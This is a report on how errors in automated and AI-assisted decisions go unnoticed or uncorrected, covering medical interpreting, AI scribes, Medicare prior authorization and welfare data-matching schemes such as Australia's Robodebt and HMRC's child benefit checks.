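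### Is AI interpreting better than nothing?

The best argument for AI interpreting is that many patients would not get a professional interpreter anyway, and an imperfect translation is probably better than none. Without AI, they would wait, rely on a relative, or manage with gestures and a few words of English. Contra Costa Health, a public system in California, has 11 full-time interpreters for more than a dozen languages. A staff member told Haynes that people had arrived in the emergency and maternity departments speaking languages that neither the interpreters nor an outside telephone service could cover.

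AI is also very cheap. Singh and colleagues estimate that ten minutes of LingualAI costs 3 or 4 cents, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by telephone or video. Haynes gives a higher price for telephone interpreters, roughly $2 to $5 a minute. LingualAI does add a delay, averaging 9.7 seconds to translate each message, but an app is available in the middle of the night.

A relative is not obviously safer. Feinberg and colleagues cite earlier research showing that untrained staff and family members make more clinically important errors than professional interpreters do. A relative can ask questions but may leave out something embarrassing. Neither of the two main trials compared AI with a relative or with no interpreter, although this argument depends on that comparison.

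Lopez Vera does not deny that AI can be better than no interpretation, but worries that hospitals will start using it where they could have provided an interpreter, and that patients who don't speak English will routinely receive a lower standard of care.

A rough calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose 1,000 patients a year need an interpreter and a hospital can supply one for 600 of them. In Feinberg's test, interpreters conveyed about 95 percent of passages without a clinically important error, and Google Translate about 67 percent. If the other 400 patients understand nothing, 57 percent of what doctors say reaches the whole group without such an error. Giving those 400 an AI interpreter as accurate as Google Translate raises the figure to 84 percent.

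If the hospital then cuts its budget and moves 300 patients from human interpreters to AI, the figure falls to 75 percent. This is still much better than the original 57 percent, so a manager could fairly say that AI had improved communication overall. But those 300 patients now have a worse service than before, and they may not know it. The hospital's log will list 1,000 completed sessions and no unmet requests, which makes it harder to argue for hiring more interpreters.

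The arithmetic also understates the harm AI can do, because it treats a wrong translation as no worse than a missing one. A doctor with no interpreter knows that the patient hasn't understood and can wait, phone someone or choose the more cautious treatment. After a fluent mistranslation, the doctor and patient may both believe that they have understood each other. This difference matters most for decisions that can wait, such as consent to planned surgery, because in an emergency the delay may be more dangerous than a mistranslation.

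The argument that AI is better than nothing is therefore convincing when no interpreter is available, but it does not justify using AI when one is. Hospitals could distinguish the two cases by recording every unmet request for an interpreter, including those where AI was used instead. The same distinction matters for deaf patients' access. Some people in Atwell's survey feared that technology would replace interpreters, while others saw a use for it when no interpreter was available.

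### The US rule on human review

American law already limits how far hospitals can rely on AI. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and its rules cover patients with limited English. According to the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, a provider must offer a qualified interpreter whenever the rules require interpreting. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

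- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

A discharge sheet about medicines would usually meet at least one of these conditions. The review directly remedies verification asymmetry because it gives the text to someone who can read both languages and correct it.

The review requirement was written for text. Haynes notes that the 2024 rule defines machine translation as automated translation of text. Live conversations are covered by the duty to offer a qualified interpreter, who must have proven skill in both languages and follow professional ethics. The federal health department has said that AI cannot replace a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent-related settings, though it allows more freedom in administrative settings.

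Hospitals still have to decide what counts as critical. Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer whom Haynes interviewed, said the rules clearly require a human but do not clearly define a critical conversation. There is also an exception for emergencies. According to the National Law Review, the department said in December 2024 that a translator could review an urgent document as soon as practicable afterwards, and that patients should be warned that a machine translation may contain errors.

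Earlier that year, the department had considered requiring providers to tell patients whenever they used machine translation, but decided against it. That decision weakens the rule in practice, because a patient who doesn't know that a machine translated their instructions has no reason to ask whether anyone reviewed them, and the doctor may assume that somebody did.

The rule appears to remain in force in December 2026. The National Health Law Program's *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (2025) described the duty to provide meaningful access as still current in December 2025, and the review requirement was still in the federal code in July 2026. The Trump administration has made English the official language and favours deregulating AI, but neither policy has repealed the requirement. Mara Youdelman of the National Health Law Program told Haynes that sharp changes in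 federal policy have made consistent enforcement difficult.

California's Assembly Bill 1242 would have stated that AI without human review does not count as a qualified interpreter or translator. The bill mainly concerned state agencies. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1242*, they would also have had to assess their clients' language needs regularly and plan how to meet them. The bill would probably have had little direct effect on private hospitals, but it would have settled a question that the federal definitions leave open.

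The bill did not pass. A committee held it on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1242* (2025). Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* (2026) reports that the legislative session ended on 31 August, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill to revive the proposal. An existing state law, AB 3030, requires a disclaimer on AI health care communications that no human has reviewed. The disclaimer gives patients a reason to be careful, but it doesn't provide anyone who can read both languages and correct a mistake.

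## Health insurance decisions and AI-written medical notes

A translator who reviews a machine-translated discharge sheet can compare it with the original. A clinician who reviews an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment usually has only the patient's file, which may lack the facts that would change the decision. A doctor who checks an AI-drafted note is in a better position than that clinician, because the doctor took part in the conversation it describes.

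### From request to refusal

Many American insurers pay for certain treatments only if they approve them beforehand, a requirement called prior authorization. Almost everyone in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover 33 million older and disabled people, needs it for some services.

Suppose an 81-year-old woman with a broken hip is recovering in a nursing facility, and her doctor wants her to stay two more weeks.

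1. **Request.** The facility sends the insurer her diagnosis, her age and her therapist's notes.
2. **Automated screening.** Software compares her file with those of similar patients and estimates that she should be ready to go home after 17 days, which is today.
3. **Human sign-off.** A clinician working for the insurer reads the file and agrees.
4. **Denial.** A letter tells her that she can walk 50 metres with a frame and no longer needs daily skilled care.
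5. **Appeal.** She or her doctor asks the insurer to reconsider.

The woman knows that she nearly fainted on the way to the bathroom last night. Her doctor knows that she walks well in the morning, when the therapist tests her, but badly by late afternoon. Neither fact is in the file. The insurer's clinician can catch errors the software made in reading the file, but cannot notice what nobody wrote down. The doctor can add the missing information on appeal.

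Reviewers sometimes get a fact wrong even when it is in the file. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma radiologist, James Webb, who documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the reviewer refused the spinal procedure because of numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal that referred to the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that AI invented these details, though a hurried human could have made either mistake. The head of the company reviewing Oklahoma's requests said he had not heard of any such errors.

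Webb could identify the error because the refusal included a reason. A federal rule now requires many insurers to give a specific reason for each denial, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute. Without a specific reason, a doctor may be sure that a patient needs the treatment but not know which fact to correct.

Doctors can also be wrong, or have a financial interest in the treatment they recommend. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which are used on chronic wounds, rose by nearly 700 percent in two years, and the health department's inspector general warned of possible fraud. An insurer that approved every request would pay for some treatments that patients don't need and that could harm them.

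### What successful appeals say about the other denials

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, gives the latest figures that include appeals. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those appealed.

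The 80.7 percent reversal rate covers only the roughly 470,000 denials that were appealed. Nobody reconsidered the other 3.6 million, so the rate doesn't establish that about 80 percent of all denials were wrong. The table shows how much the overall share of wrong denials depends on those 3.6 million. It counts every reversed denial as wrong and every upheld one as right.

| Assumed share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Number of wrong denials nobody appealed | Share of all denials that were wrong |
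|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9% |
| 20% | about 730,000 | 27% |
| 80.7%, the same as for appeals | about 2.9 million | 81% |

People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't. A doctor with limited time will appeal the denials that look most clearly mistaken, and a patient who didn't much want the treatment may not appeal. If so, the error rate among unappealed denials is below 80.7 percent. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or don't know that they can.

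The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, yet insurers reversed more than eight in ten of the appealed denials every year. If most of the strong cases were already being appealed in 2019, the success rate should have dropped as more people appealed. The consistently high rate suggests that at least some of the remaining denials would also be reversed if people appealed them, although the mix of denials may have changed too.

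A reversed denial does not always mean the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a required document, which the doctor then supplied. In that case, the insurer's denial was reasonable given the information it had, but the patient still waited for treatment they were entitled to.

A review by the health department's inspector general is a better guide. The office examined a random sample of requests that large Medicare Advantage insurers denied in one week of June 2019 and found that 13 percent had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80 percent, but it still means that about one denial in eight was wrong. These denials also predate most of the AI tools now in use.

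KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer data, for 2025, from the largest insurers. They denied 12 percent of standard Medicare Advantage requests and reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. These figures cover fewer insurers and leave out urgent requests, so the difference from 80.7 percent does not show that appeals have become less successful. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so one that reports reversing 0 percent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

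The reviewer's incentives also affect how often appeals succeed. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care has no such automatic review, and insurers there reversed 47 percent of appealed denials. The inspector general has suggested that insurers may review a case more carefully when they know an outsider will see it next.

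LeadingAge, an association of aged care providers, concluded from similar figures for 2023 that people should appeal when their plan denies coverage. This is sensible advice for someone whose doctor thinks the denial is wrong, though we cannot tell from the figures how many other people are in that position.

### The case against UnitedHealth

In October 2024, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that automation caused the increase or that the additional denials were wrong.

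UnitedHealth is also defending a lawsuit that the families of two deceased patients filed in 2023. The families allege that the company used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The company told Becker's that the tool does not make coverage decisions and is only a guide to what help a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

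Both descriptions could be partly true, because a forecast can influence a decision without formally making it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm projected, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, staff could have kept one patient longer by sending another home early, but if it applied to each patient, the people signing off would have had very little room to depart from the projection.

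The original complaint claimed that nH Predict had an error rate of over 90 percent, based on the share of appealed denials that insurers or judges had reversed. This repeats the mistake of treating appealed denials as representative of all denials. The families could still be right that the company wrongly ended their relatives' care.

The court has not yet decided whether they are. A judge allowed the case to continue in 2025, and an order of 9 March 2026 required UnitedHealth to hand over many more documents. The families won all or part of what they requested in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for the families' request to represent other patients in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling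 Order* (2026). *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still disputing in August whether the company could add a new defence.

The documents may be more informative than the appeal figures because they could show how often staff departed from the forecast and what happened to those who did.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs itself, has required prior authorization for very few services. In January 2026, it extended the requirement to 13 more services, including spinal steroid injections, in six states under a pilot called WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model). Six technology companies review the requests with the help of AI.

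According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a doctor can request approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. The company should normally answer a request within three days, and a clinician must review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

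The formal right of appeal applies only to denied claims, so a patient must have the treatment, and risk Medicare not paying for it, before anyone can appeal. A patient who cannot take that risk depends on the doctor to keep resubmitting the request.

*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington state with severe back pain. The reviewing company refused his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. In the meantime he could not drive or leave the house. Cantwell opposes the Medicare pilot and chose a sympathetic case, but the report's survey of 16 hospitals also found that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight.

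CMS has a reasonable case for checking these services. According to KFF, an earlier prior authorization programme for routine ambulance journeys saved Medicare about $650 million over four years and met the government's requirement to maintain access and quality of care. WISeR also excludes emergency care. The company reviewing Oklahoma's requests says its system immediately approves 88 percent of requests whose clinical data support approval.

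The companies' pay is more controversial because they receive a share of what Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a service. They lose the payment if a patient wins an appeal, and CMS audits their decisions. EFF, a digital rights group that sued for records about the pilot, found that a poor quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

Whether that is enough depends on how many refusals are wrong. In an invented example, a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands. It refuses 1,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly, and loses 10 of those on appeal. The 90 wrong refusals that stand earn it $9,000. If auditors notice and cut its total pay of $99,000 by 10 percent, it loses $9,900, more than the wrong refusals earned. A 5 percent cut costs it only $4,950. The penalty could work, but only if the audits find the errors and the cut is near the top of the range. CMS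 can also remove a company that is often inaccurate.

CMS noticed several problems early. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that the agency sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, the contractor in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete ones, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials. Genzeon and Zyter blamed most of their difficulties on the rushed launch.

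These letters show that complaints reached CMS and that it acted on them, so the channel between doctors and the agency was at least partly working. But missing letters and overdue answers are much easier to count than wrong refusals. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that each company uses its own proprietary algorithm, which makes it harder for doctors to work out what went wrong.

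In the program's first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other services by 19.5 percent. These figures come from a research letter in the medical journal JAMA that compared the six states with the rest of the country, summarized in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Medicare saves the same amount either way, and the companies' share is also the same unless someone successfully challenges a refusal.

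WISeR was still running in early December 2026. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a proposal to repeal it. The temporary law that funds it expires on 11 December, so WISeR's opponents may try to end the pilot through the next spending bill. CMS still plans to expand it, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

Even a successful challenge may help only one patient. In *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*, Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) write that when people win appeals over Medicaid home care, the algorithm stays the same and the next person has to appeal too. CMS could avoid this in WISeR by grouping reversed refusals by service and reason.

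### Notes that AI drafts from a conversation

Many doctors now use AI scribes, software that records and transcribes consultations. A language model turns the transcript into a draft note. The doctor corrects and signs the draft, and it becomes part of the patient's medical record.

Suppose a man tells his doctor that his brother had a heart attack at 50 and that he himself takes ibuprofen every day for his knee. The doctor listens to his heart but not his lungs. The software that writes the visit note could make several kinds of error.

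| Kind of error | What the draft says | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The lungs sounded clear | The doctor, who knows they did not listen to them. The patient may not know what the doctor was listening to |
| Omission | Nothing about ibuprofen | Either of them, if they remember that it came up |
| Misattribution | The patient had a heart attack at 50 | The patient immediately, and the doctor if they read carefully |

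The doctor can detect all three errors and fix each one by editing a sentence before signing, so there is no verification asymmetry at this stage.

Such errors are uncommon per sentence but can add up over a whole note. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in notes that language models had written from consultations. About 1.5 percent of the sentences contained something invented, and the clinicians considered 44 percent of these inventions serious enough to affect care if uncorrected. The models also left out about 3.5 percent of the sentences in the transcripts that the clinicians thought belonged in the note.

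If a note has 30 sentences and inventions occur at random, about 36 percent of notes would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in the same notes. The figures average results from 18 versions of the software. The researchers, several of whom worked for a company that makes an AI scribe, reduced serious errors by improving their instructions to the model, and newer models should do better still.

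The doctor's advantage shrinks if they wait until evening to check a day's notes. AHRQ, a US government agency for health care quality, warns that doctors who use AI scribes may remember less about their patients than if they had written the notes themselves, because people remember what they produce better than what they read. It also warns that people check a reliable system less carefully. A doctor who has signed 200 correct drafts may only skim the next one and miss an error, such as a brother's heart attack recorded as the patient's.

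Even a careful doctor would miss some errors. In Rabotin's simulated bilingual visits, AI scribes copied interpreters' mistakes into the note. A doctor who speaks only English would find that note consistent with what they had heard, and a patient who reads only Spanish could not check it.

The case for AI scribes is still good. Doctors spend a lot of time typing, often while a patient is talking to them. In a randomized trial at UCLA Health (Lukac et al., *NEJM AI*, 2025), one of two AI scribes reduced the time doctors spent on notes by about 10 percent compared with doctors who had neither, while the other made no clear difference. Doctors said the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes, most often omissions and wrong pronouns.

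An AI scribe also uses the same headings every time and does not tire by the end of a clinic. The notes it replaces were far from perfect, as patients in the OpenNotes survey reported. An AI draft that a doctor has checked only needs to be better than those notes, and it may well be.

### Correcting a signed note

After the doctor signs, the patient may be the only person with a reason to look for errors. Since 2021, American rules have generally required health care providers to let patients see their notes electronically without delay. But a patient usually sees the note after the doctor has written the prescription or sent the referral. If the man reads his note that evening, he can question the heart attack recorded in it before his next appointment. If he first reads it a year later, other doctors may have copied the heart attack into their own notes, making it look as though several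 had confirmed it.

The patient cannot edit the note himself, but under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, he can ask the clinic to amend it. The clinic has 60 days to respond and can extend this by 30 days. It can refuse if it decides the note is accurate and complete, or in most cases if another provider created it. It must explain a refusal in writing. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, which the clinic has to include when it shares the disputed information.

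This procedure lets the patient object but leaves the decision with the clinic. It works well for the heart attack, because the doctor can check his history and correct the note in a minute. It works less well if the man says he mentioned chest pain and the doctor doesn't remember it. The note doesn't mention chest pain, so a clinic that relies on it will conclude that it is complete.

AI scribes could help here because, unlike a doctor typing from memory, they start with a recording. If the clinic has kept it, someone can listen and find out whether the man mentioned chest pain. The recording won't settle every question, since a doctor can examine a patient's lungs without speaking. Keeping it also creates a privacy risk, and some patients would prefer the clinic to delete it. A clinic could limit the risk by keeping recordings for only a few weeks, long enough for patients to read their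 notes and raise objections.

An uncorrected note can also lead an insurer to refuse to cover treatment. Suppose an AI scribe leaves out the six weeks of physiotherapy that a woman tried before asking for a spinal injection, and her doctor signs the note without noticing. The insurer's software finds no record of physiotherapy and recommends a refusal. A clinician reviewing the case reads the same note and agrees. Both have applied the rules correctly to an incomplete record, and an audit that used only the file would confirm their decision. The woman knows she did the physiotherapy, but an appeal is unlikely to succeed until her doctor corrects the note.

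## Benefit debts and cancellations based on matched data

In data matching, a benefits agency compares its own records with another body's, such as the tax office's, and treats a mismatch as grounds for a debt or a stopped payment. The claimant usually knows the reason for the mismatch, because it concerns when they worked or where they lived, but the agency knows only that the records differ.

A mismatch between two records may mean that the claimant hid something, that one record is wrong, or that both are right but measure different things. The last was often the case in Australia.

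### How Robodebt turned correct records into debts

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched welfare records with tax records, ran from 2015 to 2019. A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but employers told the tax office what they had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, described the method in passages that Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces. It worked roughly like this:

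1. Software compared the employer's figure with the earnings the person had declared to Centrelink.
2. If the two differed, Centrelink told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.
4. Wherever the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the software recorded an overpayment and raised a debt.

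Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13, earning nothing. She declares this correctly, and her employer correctly reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including those in which she earned nothing.

Under a simplified benefit of A$700 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the software would calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in all. A 10 percent penalty would bring the debt to A$5,720.

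The table compares her with two invented claimants who also earned A$26,000 that year, but who worked while claiming and declared nothing.

| Earnings over the year | True overpayment | Overpayment after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 a fortnight, then nothing while claiming | A$0 | A$5,200 |
| A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including while claiming | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |
| Nothing at first, then A$2,000 a fortnight while claiming | A$9,100 | A$5,200 |

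Averaging gives the right answer only for the person with steady pay. It produces a false debt for the honest claimant and understates the debt of the one who owes most. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings. Averaging is a particular problem for students, because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide.

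The software would have treated the woman correctly if her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, since it often averaged over the period the employer gave. But the Commission found that those periods could be inaccurate, and exact dates would not help someone whose hours changed every week.

Replying did not necessarily help either. If the website showed the woman a figure of A$26,000 and she confirmed it because it was correct, the software could still average it and charge her.

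### Moving the burden of proof

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who found a mismatch would talk to the recipient, examine the file and, if necessary, use legal powers to get information from the employer. The officer had to establish that a debt existed. Under Robodebt, Centrelink presented a figure and the recipient had to disprove it, sometimes for work done five years earlier.

This made being right much less useful, because the woman may be certain that she had no job in the second half of the year but unable to prove it if she threw away her payslips or her employer has closed. Nobody gave her a reason to keep the payslips when she declared her income.

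Officials defended averaging to the Commonwealth Ombudsman as the best available evidence when a recipient had not taken the opportunity to provide something better. Silence is weak evidence of a debt, though, because people may not reply if they have moved house, are ill or cannot find the documents. Asking recipients first makes some sense, since they know when they worked, but Centrelink could then have asked the employer.

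A long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already provided. The agency might already have held the proof it was demanding from those people.

### What officials knew about Robodebt

The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. An early pilot suggested that 60 percent of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. The Commission found that managers nevertheless measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. Both figures measured output, and false debts increased them.

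The minister's briefings during 2016 did not include staff concerns. The worker's allegations reached Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, in January 2017. He took less than 15 minutes to dictate comments for the journalist, none of which addressed incorrect debts. The Commission also found that officials concealed critical information from the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme that year.

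Recipients who challenged their debts produced further evidence. Shorten, then government services minister, said in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, began questioning the legal basis for averaging in 2016. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable.

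The department neither appealed against these rulings nor stopped averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Commission's explanation that an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. By accepting each loss, the government avoided that publicity.

Robodebt was therefore only partly a case of verification asymmetry. Recipients and frontline staff could see errors they could not correct, but by 2017 the officials who could correct them also had ample evidence of them. A better way to report errors would have achieved little while senior officials were ignoring the reports they already had.

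The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Those totals include every debt that relied on averaging, some of which may have been roughly correct, so they don't measure the error rate.

Compensation for the harm has taken longer. People who joined a class action received about A$112 million in 2022. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered for a share. That works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Those who choose an individual assessment instead of a fixed payment will wait until at least mid-2028.

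### Michigan made the same mistake earlier

Michigan's unemployment agency had already accused people of fraud based on averaged wages. Its MiDAS system searched employers' and claimants' records for signs of fraud. When it flagged someone, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, it sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox the person may have had no reason to check and allowed 10 days for a reply. It then sent a letter announcing the fraud charge, and after a 30-day appeal period it began taking money from the person's wages and tax refunds. The agency had meanwhile laid off hundreds of employees who used to investigate fraud.

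Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent.

The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The error rate depends on which cases are counted, which is probably why the 85 percent figure in Psyche lies between these two rates. Staff involvement seems to have reduced errors, unless staff simply received stronger cases, but nearly half of the reviewed accusations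 were still reversed.

In 72 percent of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have broken the rules, but the agency could not prove it, and an agency should have to prove any accusation of fraud it makes.

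Appeals had exposed the problem much earlier. In April 2014, a judge blamed a false fraud finding on a "glitch" in MiDAS, according to Government Technology. Michigan Public (2016) reports that the state's Auditor General later found that only 8 percent of the fraud findings survived an appeal, and that many people had never received notice of the accusation. People who don't know about an accusation cannot dispute it, even if they would easily see that it was false.

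### When the error is in the law

In both schemes, claimants could see the error because it concerned their own work. The faults in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework were much harder for claimants to see. The framework tracks whether unemployed people complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments, and penalizes repeated failures. It does not depend on data matching. The heaviest of the usual penalties cancels the person's payment, leaving them without it for four weeks and requiring them to reapply.

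Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of someone who kept failing to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament changed the word "must" in the law to "may" so that officials could decide whether the penalty was appropriate. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day might now keep their payment.

Nobody changed the software to reflect the new law, so when an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the system automatically cancelled the payment without anyone considering the choice that the law required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful. The Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 such cancellations, affecting 964 people.

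Very few job seekers could have detected the error, though a welfare lawyer might have. Someone who turned up in the afternoon knew they had, and may well have thought the cancellation harsh. But to know that it was unlawful, they would have needed to learn that one word of a statute had changed and that no official had considered their circumstances. Services Australia, the agency that now makes these decisions, did not explain its penalties well enough in writing for them to learn this.

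The agencies could not see the error either, although they should have been able to. The policy staff who proposed the new wording assumed the department's lawyers knew how the software worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the wording would require. Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean, then accepted the department's assurance that the amendment was not meant to change anything.

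Later quality checks missed the error because Services Australia assumed that the automatic cancellations complied with the law. Outside lawyers discovered it in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost 10 months to pause the cancellations, and the system cancelled another 45 people's payments after that.

Some of the 964 people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled might still have lost them if an official had considered their circumstances. By December 2025 the department had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the 964, or 68 percent. Others who wanted compensation had to find old information to support their claims, which the Ombudsman considered unfair because the agencies had made the error. The department accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations addressed to it.

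Many of those affected were poorly placed to do this. First Nations people made up 46 percent of them, compared with 16 percent of people using the employment service. Across the whole group, 24 percent had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness or mental illness.

The system had other faults too. Brookes reports in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that at least three software defects since 2018 had wrongly put people in the penalty stage or kept them there too long, and that the department repaid 1,280 people a total of A$1.2 million. Someone who kept their own count of missed appointments might have noticed that kind of error.

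### British travel records and child benefit

The UK tax authority, HMRC, had a good reason to use data matching. It pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and claimants normally have to live in the UK. But after a child is born, HMRC may not hear from the family again until the child is 16, so people who move abroad can keep receiving the money for years. Fraud and error of all kinds cost about £270 million in 2024–25, or 2 percent of spending on the benefit. HMRC pointed out that investigating suspicious cases is less of a burden than regularly asking every family to prove its eligibility.

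HMRC asked the Home Office, which holds airline passenger data, to identify claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Because the data have obvious gaps, someone who cancels a holiday at the last minute can appear to have left, and someone who flies out and returns by ferry can appear never to have come back.

In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked HMRC's payroll tax records and excluded people who were evidently still working in the UK. Of the 3,656 claimants HMRC went on to investigate, 61 percent were ineligible.

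HMRC expanded the programme in August 2025 and dropped the payroll check because its temporary staff lacked the experience to do it. The travel search also grew from one year to five, although no one at HMRC had planned this, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. For trips to most European countries, HMRC sent claimants a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. It stopped each person's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry.

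HMRC stopped benefit payments to 23,794 people. By 27 July 2026, it had confirmed that about 14,400 of them (61 percent) were eligible and about 9,300 (39 percent) were not, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, Marks (2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 people (90 percent) were eligible. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* describes families there who flew out of Belfast, came home through Dublin and found their payments had stopped.

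These figures are probably close but not exact. Once problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so a few may have kept money they were not entitled to. It also ended payments to people who never answered, some of whom may have been eligible.

HMRC says that staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. This did little to protect claimants, because the staff were looking at the same faulty match. When HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check, it automatically restored 5,327 people's payments. More than a fifth of those suspended could have kept their money if HMRC had checked its own records first.

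Claimants alerted HMRC by phone rather than through formal complaints. Calls about the enquiries rose from 132 in one week in mid-September to 3,205 in the last week of October, while complaints about Child Benefit did not increase. HMRC later cited the low number of complaints, and the £3,200 in compensation it had paid to 51 people, as evidence about claimants' experience.

### How the errors could have come out sooner

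In all four cases, someone had good evidence of the problem well before the agency stopped.

| System | Early evidence | When the agency stopped | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Judge blames a "glitch" in April 2014 | August 2015 | 15 months |
| Robodebt | Heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 | November 2019 | Nearly 3 years |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | Outside lawyers raise the error in September 2023 | July 2024 | Almost 10 months |
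| UK child benefit | Calls from claimants rise in early October 2025 | End of October 2025 | About 4 weeks |

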